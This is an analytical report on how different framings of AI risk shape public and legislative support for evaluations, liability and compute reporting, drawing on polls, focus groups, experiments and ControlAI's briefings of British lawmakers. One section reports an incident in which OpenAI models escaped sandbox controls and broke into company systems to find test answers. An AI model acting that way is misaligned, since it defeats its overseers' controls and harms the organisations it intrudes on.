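Trippenbach and colleagues describe how this could happen. Parents worry about chatbots, workers worry about their jobs, and legislators begin to hear from several groups at once. A scandal over a chatbot and a teenager's suicide then leads to a law. If its drafters write it broadly, it may require testing before release, independent audits, clearer liability and protection for whistleblowers. Officials could later apply the same powers to more dangerous systems. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment".

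They also acknowledge that the process could stop early. A government might respond to the suicide with an age limit for chatbots and consider the matter closed. Companies might organise against the campaign and call it a moral panic.

One way to check the strategy is to look at what people ask for once a present harm has moved them to act. Most of the table's examples come from The Contentious Politics of AI Network, which recorded campaigns and their results in early 2026. The proposals for a jobs guarantee and a basic income come from Jain, who reports that voters would support such measures if AI caused the problems they fear.

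| Source of concern | What people sought, won or would support | Closest of the three safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Refusal of planning permission, a pause in construction, an end to tax breaks, payment of extra energy costs, disclosure of energy use | Compute reporting, but only through energy disclosure |
| Sexual deepfakes and harm to children | Removal of abusive material within 48 hours, online-safety rules for chatbots, lawsuits against AI companies | Liability |
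| Jobs | AI safeguards in nurses' contracts, a jobs guarantee, a basic income | None |

Opponents of data centres object to the machines used to train advanced AI, but companies can meet many of their demands without changing the AI models. After an outcry over electricity bills, Anthropic pledged to cover the extra energy costs its data centres created, and most large technology firms signed a similar pledge. Households may have no further complaint once their bills stop rising.

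A pause in construction would slow the growth of computing power, which some people worried about catastrophe would welcome, but it would not help a government find out whether any existing model was dangerous. Disclosing energy use would be more informative, since a very large electricity bill indicates a very large computing facility, but the government still would not know which training runs took place there.

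Concern for children leads more directly to liability. Families have sued chatbot companies, and Google and Character.AI settled a case over a child's suicide. Such cases give developers a reason to test how their products respond to vulnerable users. These tests don't measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so the benefit for advanced AI safety would have to come from the institutions the law created, such as trained auditors and a regulator that can demand documents.

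Unions have won limits on AI through bargaining. About 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in early 2026, with AI among the issues, and won AI safeguards in their contracts for the first time. However, these contracts bind the hospitals, not the companies that built the AI models. A basic income would help people who lost their jobs, but it wouldn't make AI less likely to cause an accident.

The newsletter is sympathetic to the campaigns it covers, and its examples are not a representative sample of public demands. Survey respondents do favour compulsory tests when a pollster describes them, as the University of Maryland found for programs that decide who gets a loan or a job. But the campaigns suggest that people seldom propose evaluations or compute reporting unprompted. For the strategy to work, somebody has to put those measures into a bill and keep the support of people who joined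 the campaigns for other reasons.

A trial could test that step. Researchers would randomly assign people to read warnings about jobs, children, data centres or extinction, ask them to write their own demand to a legislator, and only then show them a list of measures that included evaluations, liability and compute reporting. No published trial appears to have done this.

### A small group with strong views

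A warning's average appeal is a poor guide to how much action it produces if a few people do most of the campaigning. Suppose that 1,000 people read a warning about jobs and 50 of them sign a petition. Another 1,000 read a warning about extinction and only five sign, but two of those five then campaign for ten hours a week. The jobs warning gets ten times as many signatures, but the extinction warning produces more than 1,000 hours of campaigning in a year.

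A MaxDiff average would hide those two people. If 3% of participants chose an extinction message whenever they could and almost everyone else rejected it, the theme would still score very badly. Each participant saw the three extinction messages about ten times in total, so the data could show whether such a group exists, but the published results give averages for themes and for groups such as women or people over 65. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that members of the AI safety community are unusual in responding to warnings of mortal danger, and suggest studying this.

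The AI safety community has long relied on a few well-placed people. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how supporters played an "inside game" by taking jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks, and turned to protest only more recently. Campaigners who warn of extinction have also recruited British parliamentarians without first building mass support.

Their demonstrations are still small. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a march through London's King's Cross in February 2026 as the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. Around 300 people took part, and the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Independent* covered it. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. But it organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, so the turnout doesn't show how well warnings of extinction alone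 mobilise people.

Lack of money may also limit how many people act. The Social Change Lab report *AI in on the march. Is the the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) estimates that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. It also describes a movement divided between people who address immediate harms and people who prioritise extinction risk. A frame could seem ineffective because nobody has paid to organise the people it persuades.

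Even a small minority of voters could matter to the invented legislator. In Jain's poll, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. In a district of 100,000 voters, that would be 2,000 people, more than the 1,200 opponents who were enough to block the bill. But naming AI in a survey is easier than changing one's vote over it. Some of the 2,000 would already support the legislator, others never would, and they might disagree on whether they wanted compulsory evaluations or a complete halt.

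## Backlash against warnings and against optimism

A warning about AI can fail to persuade people without harming the campaign behind it, whereas backlash sets the campaign back. Journalists and politicians often call any hostile reception "backlash", although people can reject a warning for quite different reasons.

Suppose the head of an AI company publishes an article warning that AI could escape human control and calling for a law to require evaluations. One reader thinks AI could never escape human control. Another suspects that the company would profit from the law. A third finds the article frightening and stops reading, and a fourth turns against the proposal on hearing that her party's leader has attacked it. A better example of the danger might persuade the first reader, but it would do little to persuade the others.

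| Response | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Disbelief in the claim | People find the danger more plausible after a better argument or example from the same sender |
| Distrust of the messenger | The same text persuades fewer people when it carries a company's name |
| Avoidance | People who are free to choose skip or abandon frightening articles more often than calm ones |
| Partisan opposition | A party's voters become less supportive of a proposal when they learn that their leaders oppose it |

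Even when one of these responses appears, a warning has harmed a safety measure only if support for that measure is lower than in a control group.

### Disbelief and the Hugging Face incident

Engagious, the consultancy whose focus groups favoured a story running from current problems to future catastrophe, arrived at that story after an earlier version had failed. It ran dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened to it.

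In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a real accident.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were mainly looking for answers to the tests, and no human had directed them to attack another company. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) says the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour inside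 a hospital or power grid could have done far more harm.

Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants stopped seeing talk of catastrophe as fearmongering. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that people take mortal danger more seriously when they have a real event to picture.

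The groups were small and were not a random sample of Americans, and Engagious published neither the dial scores nor the number of participants. The script also changed in other ways between rounds. The second version admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising.

Replacing the executives with an incident also changed both the messenger and the evidence. Conservatives may have needed an example, or they may have distrusted the three men. A study could test this by having Altman tell the Hugging Face story to one group and a neutral narrator tell it to another. Much of what the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI, so people who dismiss a company's predictions may still accept its admission of a failure. But the participants may not have known that the facts came from OpenAI.

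Disbelief did not appear to reduce support for the measures in the script. In the first round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
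- more say for citizens over data centres

The first of the six measures is a form of evaluation, but none of them is liability or compute reporting. Participants already approved of the measures, so making catastrophe seem plausible could not have raised their approval much. It might have raised the issue's salience, but Engagious did not report on that.

Conservatives mistrusted bureaucracy, so they preferred the specific proposals to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals feared that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" These liberals could accept that AI was dangerous and still doubt how much of the danger a law would prevent.

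The incident can also be used to support more than one remedy. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards, including slower gains in capability where necessary. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety would be solved "in the open", with broad access to AI for defenders everywhere. A campaigner who tells the story without naming a measure could therefore increase support for either restricting powerful models or sharing them.

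### The charge that warnings serve donors

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, has made the best-known attacks on the motives behind AI warnings. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his term for a network of groups that rich donors pay to spread fear. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the evidence Sacks gave.

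Sacks relied partly on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money, more than $1 billion by her count, to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. She concludes that the network is "top down" rather than grassroots. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

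The map is evidence that many groups share funders, but it doesn't show that their messages changed American opinion. The poll is a poor test of this because the two countries differ in many other ways. A better test would compare Americans who have encountered the groups' messages with similar Americans who have not.

Open Philanthropy, the largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's map, replied that it supported non-partisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, argued in reply to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He also said that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

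Adelstein's second point is logically sound. The first fits polls in which few voters name AI as a main concern, even when they expect extinction. But it is less decisive than it seems, because some campaigners who fear extinction now recommend messages about jobs and children. We therefore can't tell from a voter's worry about jobs who paid for the message that prompted it.

### The charge that warnings serve companies

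Sacks separately accuses AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules that are supposed to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner quotes him as saying that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Fortune (2026) reported that he repeated the charge in August 2026 in response to second-hand claims about how powerful Amodei expected Anthropic to become.

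Sacks made it again when Amodei published his legislative proposals on 30 November, this time giving an economic reason. He wrote that compulsory assessments, audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports both the proposals and his reply.

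A fixed cost stays about the same however large the company is. Suppose compulsory tests and audits cost every developer $10 million a year. A company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, whereas a start-up with sales of $20 million would spend half. The large company might welcome a law requiring them even if it had no interest in safety, because the law would remove some of its competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that large developers already employ the lawyers and security staff they would need to get through a complicated certification process.

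A law can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the rules to apply to "frontier" companies, those that build the most advanced models. A start-up that adapts a small model for a hospital might then have no obligations under the law. But a law with a fixed compute threshold would cover more firms each year as training runs grew. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and alter. Exempting such models protects small firms but leaves that risk in place.

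The fixed-cost argument is also stronger against some measures than others. The Washington Examiner article lists new liability costs, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports among the barriers it accuses Anthropic of supporting. Disclosure and evaluations do impose fixed costs. Liability compensation depends on the damage a company causes, so a careful start-up might pay very little, though it would still need insurance and perhaps lawyers. Compute reporting above a high threshold would cost most start-ups nothing.

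If people judged the charge of regulatory capture on these grounds, it should reduce support for evaluations more than support for liability or compute reporting. No published experiment appears to have tested this frame-by-measure effect, and people might instead turn against everything a distrusted company recommends.

Amodei's defenders reply that the companies are asking for limits on themselves. VandeHei and Allen note that most businesses fight regulation and suggest that perhaps readers should believe those that beg for it. Amodei's proposals would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs and releases. The company had also recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Such delays are better evidence of sincerity than an essay because they cost money, although a company that leads its rivals can afford them more easily. Sacks had complained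 that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI" (the DMV issues driving licences). In August, the headline of the Fortune article replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Sacks's motives are open to the same question. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether he was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles. It also asked whether Anthropic could credibly express fear while raising and spending billions to advance AI. Either side may have a financial interest and still be right about the rules.

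### Distrust from several sides

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed, organised another in 2026 to denounce his company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading.

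Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the centre also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Sacks had complained that Anthropic wanted too much regulation. People who heard both complaints might well trust the company less, even though the critics wanted opposite things from Congress.

Safety researchers signed the statement alongside open-source advocates, AI ethicists and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The signatories include Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate technology, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The list shows how widely distrust has spread among experts and activists,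 but not how common it is among voters.

Some critics want regulation because they distrust the companies. The academic Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that regulation "should never come from industry" (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026).

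Members of Congress who distrust AI executives have also drawn different conclusions from that distrust. In October 2026 the Republican senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". The Democratic representative Ro Khanna said that people could not trust billionaires to make the decisions that keep them safe. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports both remarks. Moreno wanted less alarm, whereas Khanna's complaint is a reason for the government to make those decisions instead.

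People who seem to distrust a messenger may also disagree with the proposal. When a draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October, critics objected that it would override state AI laws and that it defined a catastrophe as an incident causing at least 50 deaths. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replace them, and similar definitions already appear in state laws, according to Curi. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with some bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture. He still thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing because it would have displaced state laws, an objection that a more trusted sponsor would not have changed.

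### Experiments on the messenger

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether challenging a chatbot's neutrality makes it less persuasive. In a preregistered experiment, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a short warning that the chatbot was politically biased against their side. ChatGPT was less persuasive with those who had read the warning.

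The experiment suggests that Sacks's attacks could make company warnings less effective, since a short message reduced the persuasive effect of a long conversation. But the experiment used a chatbot discussing economics, so the result may not apply to company warnings about AI. An attack could also make a warning less persuasive without causing backlash against a policy. If a warning that used to raise support for evaluations by six points now raised it by four, it would still increase support.

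Brodeur and colleagues found that it made very little difference whether their messages about AI and energy cited a scientist or a news article. Neither source had an obvious financial stake in AI, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to warnings from a company that sells it. Researchers could show people the same warning attributed to a scientist, an AI executive or a nurse, then ask whether they support evaluations, liability and compute reporting. No published study appears to have done this.

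### Avoidance and repeated warnings

Most framing experiments are badly suited to detecting avoidance because researchers pay participants to read texts that they could skip in ordinary life. To measure it, researchers would have to offer a choice of articles, randomly vary how frightening the headlines were, and record which articles people opened and how long they stayed on them.

The Engagious groups offer little support for Trippenbach and colleagues' idea that people avoid reminders of death. The Hugging Face story horrified many participants, but they still discussed it and compared it to *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They had agreed to attend a discussion, though, so people who prefer to avoid the subject may have stayed away.

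Repeated warnings could also become less persuasive. Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026 and again on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after the first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Some people might conclude that the danger was never urgent, while others might become angry at the government for ignoring it.

People who warn about AI rarely give a date by which they expect harm, so years can pass without clearly proving them wrong. Each year without a disaster may still make their warnings less believable, and an accident such as the Hugging Face incident may restore some belief. No published experiment appears to have shown people a series of unfulfilled AI warnings and then measured their support for safety measures.

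### Opposition from party leaders

In September 2026, Trump gave his supporters a clear cue to oppose Amodei's proposal to slow AI. He rejected it as a gift to China, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), a commentary that defends Amodei. On 14 September he called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Altman and Musk had backed the proposal within hours of its publication. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) reported the next day that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

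About six weeks before Trump made these remarks, the conservatives in the first Engagious round had already rejected the executives' warnings, so his remarks can't explain their response. Sacks had been making similar attacks since the previous year, but Engagious did not ask whether participants had heard of them.

Republican voters also don't seem to judge every safety measure along party lines. Most Trump voters in the Institute for Family Studies' poll, for example, wanted to allow legal action against AI companies over serious harm to children. Conservative men in the Engagious groups feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained, but most supported a binding international agreement. People who oppose slowing AI may therefore still support liability for AI companies, or limits that also apply to China.

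Democrats send a different cue. Senator Chris Murphy told Curi that his party should make an issue of the AI industry's political money and protect workers and children. A Democrat who follows this advice might distrust an executive's warning about extinction but support strict rules for the executive's company. To measure the effect of such cues, researchers would have to describe the same proposal to all participants but tell only some of them which politicians support or oppose it. No such experiment on evaluations, liability or compute reporting appears to have been published.

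### Whether warnings have reduced support for safety measures

None of the experiments described so far reported that a warning reduced support for a specific safety measure. Even Roniger's fear article, which participants found the least credible of the three, raised support for regulation.

These experiments left out the conditions in which backlash seems most likely. None appears to have attributed a warning to an AI company, disclosed who funded it, or followed it with an attack by a party leader. The experiments also can't rule out backlash among a minority. Suppose a company's warning raises support for evaluations by six points among 70% of people and lowers it by ten points among the 30% who distrust the company. Average support rises by 1.2 points (0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10), so the campaign looks like a modest success even though it reduced support among almost a third of people.

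### Backlash against optimism

Governments that promise great benefits from AI can provoke hostility too. IPPR (2026), a British think tank with close links to the governing Labour Party, warned in April that the government risked a "techlash" unless it shared AI's benefits with the public. It argued that policy had concentrated on accelerating growth and had failed to explain how AI would improve most people's lives. It also described a growing coalition against AI that included people protesting about extreme risks, copyright and children's safety.

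The think tank IPPR recommends that the government steer AI towards public benefit. Its proposals include returning gains from public investments in AI to citizens, placing AI engineers in schools and hospitals, changing taxes that reward firms for replacing workers, and enforcing competition law more strongly. IPPR also warns that safety tests are becoming less reliable, but its main recommendations do not cover evaluations, liability or compute reporting. A government could therefore follow its advice and calm the public without changing the rules for dangerous models.

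IPPR's warning is a forecast, made while it was promoting its own programme, and it did not test whether optimistic messages cause hostility. The Engagious groups provide some support for the warning. Participants heard a "techno-optimistic" script as well as the one in favour of safety rules, and they doubted the optimistic script's promises about health, longevity, food and the economy. They did not believe that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use, or that it would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

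Experiments give less reason to expect a backlash. Battiston and colleagues' optimistic speech slightly reduced demand for government intervention, which is the effect an optimist would want. Brodeur and colleagues' positive texts increased support for subsidies. The only possible sign of backlash is that Battiston and colleagues' optimistic speech slightly raised support for constraints on technology companies, but their other two speeches did too, and the comprehension quiz may explain part of the rise.

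Scale and timing could explain why the focus groups were more sceptical. The Engagious script promised "miraculous" improvements, while the optimistic politician spoke mainly of productivity and jobs. Battiston and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and by September 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting a growing American backlash over data centres, electricity bills and possible job losses. People who connect AI with a higher electricity bill have a reason to doubt a promise of prosperity, whether or not they have heard warnings about extinction.

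Sacks draws the opposite lesson from public hostility. In January, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, which suggests that leaders should counter fear with more optimism. If IPPR is right, more optimistic messages won't help unless people also see benefits in their own lives. A trial could compare an optimistic speech with the same speech plus a specific commitment, such as a payment to every household from AI profits.

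Speakers who combine hope with warnings annoy some people on both sides. Lawmakers complained to Curi that executives alternate between "prosperity and doom", sometimes in the same appearance. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the dangers are grave. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he is frustrated that Amodei opens with AI's great potential and asserts, with little argument, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei sees no contradiction between hope and warnings, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it.

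Battiston and colleagues' balanced speech also mixed hopes with fears, and it raised demand for intervention less than the pessimistic speech did. Mixing the two seems to have weakened the message without turning people against it. But the speaker was a fictional politician, and listeners may be less forgiving of an executive who warns about a product while selling it.

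## How legislators respond to different framings

Legislators hear about AI in different circumstances from people who take online surveys. A member of parliament may get a private briefing, newspaper articles and emails from constituents, and has to consider how colleagues will react to any position. A message that does badly in a survey might therefore do well with legislators, or the reverse.

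### Emails to American state legislators

The best experiment on how legislators respond to different framings of AI dates from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. In *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe working with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, offering information about AI and an invitation to a webinar. The field experiment measured what recipients did during their ordinary work.

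Each email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only a description of the think tank, which served as the control. Each also used one of two issue frames, making six versions. One frame stressed economic and technological competition, and its story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The other stressed ethics, and its story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

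The researchers recorded whether each office clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that stories raised engagement by 34% over the control email, and expert information by 28%. The ethical frame attracted as much engagement as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party.

These are relative increases. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email (an invented figure), 134 of every 1,000 would have responded to a story. The control email linked only to the think tank's website, so part of the difference may be because the other emails had more interesting links.

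The experiment measured engagement with emails, not votes or funding decisions. A legislator could read about the wrongful arrest and still oppose any limit on facial recognition, and in some offices an assistant may have been the one who clicked. None of the emails presented AI as a potential catastrophe. The experiment suggests that a present harm can attract as much attention from legislators as competition with China, but it doesn't show whether either frame increases support or funding for evaluations, liability or compute reporting.

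A story that interests both parties could still divide them later. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff argue in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policy won support from both parties partly because neither party owned the issue. A campaigner who ties AI to an existing dispute, such as criminal justice, can set off the usual partisan reactions. On this account, the Williams story could divide the parties in a way that clicks would not reveal. The paper draws on case studies from three states and a follow-up survey of 129 state legislative offices, but the survey is weak evidence because only about 2% of the offices invited took part.

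### Whether Congress follows the public's framing

Public debate could also influence legislators indirectly, by changing which aspects of AI they talk about. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for this effect in 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation (close to an opportunity frame), ethics (mostly present harms) and competition with other countries.

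Schiff then counted the tweets by week and tested whether Congress used a frame more often in weeks when the public did. The table shows the change in congressional tweets associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in public tweets.

| Subject of the tweets | Usual number from Congress per week | Increase | Increase (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4 | 0.003 |
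| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2 | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1 | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7 | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public appears to influence Congress only in discussions of AI in general or its economic side. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks. The result for innovation is statistically significant and the result for ethics is not, but a rough calculation from the p-values suggests that chance alone could easily produce the difference. The effects are also tiny, at about half an extra tweet a week from all of Congress for innovation.

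The ethics frame's share of AI tweets by members of Congress grew from almost nothing to around half over the period, while its share of public AI tweets rose only from 5–6% to 8%. A surge of ethical concern among people tweeting about AI therefore probably did not cause the shift in Congress. The *New York Times* may have influenced legislators, since its AI coverage was associated with more congressional tweets, but the association was not statistically significant for ethics alone (p = 0.079).

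A second model, which included Congress, the public and the newspaper together and allowed for delays of up to two weeks, showed a similar pattern. Schiff still warns against treating the results as proof of causation, because an outside event could prompt everyone to tweet at once. People who use the hashtag #AI are also a poor sample of voters.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, towns and cities, one with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and the other with 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT was released between them. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, far more than sampling error would explain. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which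 halved the gap between the parties.

The officials also became more pessimistic. In 2022, 35% expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative and 37% expected it to be positive. A year later, 55% expected a negative effect and 22% a positive one.

Officials' support varied widely by policy. The table gives the share of officials across both surveys who thought each policy would benefit the country.

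| Policy | Support |
|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80% |
| Retraining for workers | 76% |
| Rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair | 72% |
| Stronger antitrust rules | 58% |
| Stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions | 55% |
| Audits of hiring software for bias | 52% |
| Universal basic income | 24% |

The list included neither liability nor compute reporting. Hiring audits, a form of evaluation aimed at a present harm, had 20 points less support than general rules on safety and fairness. The difference might reflect the officials' priorities, but it might also arise because many people endorse safety and fairness in general and hesitate over a specific duty for employers.

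These officials were not randomly assigned to a message, so the rise in support can't be credited to a frame. The second survey overlapped with the release of the *Statement on AI Risk*, but it also followed months of news about chatbots and new products that officials could try. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences. In addition, 57% of the officials thought it unlikely that they would have to make a decision about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make one.

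### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI campaigns for a ban on AI far more capable than humans. Since late 2024, its staff have warned British parliamentarians in private briefings that AI could cause a catastrophe, and have asked them to endorse a short text publicly.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies say reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for its contribution to growth, innovation and public services, but adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

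The text therefore combines a catastrophe frame, an opportunity frame and an appeal to national security, and a parliamentarian could sign mainly for one of these reasons. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who supports the campaign, gave several of them when Ahmed (2026) interviewed her for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* She warned of an existential risk, but also said that Britain was falling behind in AI development and that she wanted serious investment in the country's own AI as well as guardrails.

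In May 2026, the supporters' page on ControlAI's website named 120 different British parliamentarians who had endorsed the text. Of these, 32 were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The rest, about 90, sat at Westminster, roughly half of them in the unelected House of Lords. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives a slightly higher total of more than 125 and also claims over 30 supporters among Canadian lawmakers.

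In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's briefings, recalls that when the group first showed staffers and MPs the statement it wanted lawmakers to sign, they predicted that no one would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed it.

García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster. The totals suggest that this was true for a while, but growth later slowed. By mid-May 2025, one in three of the 70 or so lawmakers briefed, or roughly 25, were supporters. The total passed 100 in December, a gain of about 11 a month, and reached 125 in early May 2026, or about five a month. The lawmakers who were easiest to persuade may have signed first.

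### Why extinction might work in a private briefing

Existential risk came last among six themes when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on the American public. The theme did better with parliamentarians, possibly because a briefing differs from that test in several ways.

People who brief legislators can draw on experts' authority. García Martínez's earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, advises against simply asserting that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner lacks the standing to answer convincingly. She shows people the 2023 statement and its signatories instead. A briefer can also respond to objections, which a one-sentence survey message can't do. If parliamentarians reply that technology executives are exaggerating to attract investment, García Martínez can point to Geoffrey Hinton, who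 left Google to speak about the risks.

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and most legislators start out knowing little about AI. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with it, and their few assistants rarely had time to research it. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. Framing AI as a potential catastrophe may be more effective with these legislators because it is unusual.

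The briefing includes actions that legislators can take. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what use it was to go home "very aware", and since then García Martínez has mentioned possible next steps earlier in the conversation. This fits the success of Roniger's hope article, which also told readers that something could be done.

Unlike the message test, signing ControlAI's text also doesn't force a choice between dangers, so a parliamentarian can endorse it and still campaign on child safety. Persuading one parliamentarian in three is a success, even if the other two dislike the message.

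Colleagues and voters matter too. According to García Martínez, early supporters took the greatest risk to their reputations, and after 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing others. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* discusses research that makes this plausible. When American legislators joined a new committee, their usual allies began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. Briefers also cite a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. A legislator may therefore learn that the policy is popular without learning that voters find the extinction argument unappealing. Members of the House of Lords have less reason to worry about voters' reactions because they never face an election.

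Legislators may not differ much from other audiences. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* finds that legislators and the public learn in largely similar ways from expert research on the costs of proposed policies. If that is also true of AI, ordinary voters might sign ControlAI's statement at about the same rate as legislators after a 45-minute briefing from the same person.

### The missing comparison group

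All these explanations assume that the extinction argument helped. ControlAI's results can't show that it did, because nobody knows how many of the same people would have signed after a different briefing. García Martínez and her colleagues might have won as many signatures, or more, with a statement about fraud and deepfakes. The people who accepted a meeting may already have been worried about AI. García Martínez also credits outside events, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was adequate. If she is right, concern about a present harm helped to win support for a statement about extinction.

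*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. They calculate that about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting, and rank it among the fastest and cheapest campaigns they found. Both disclose that they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found.

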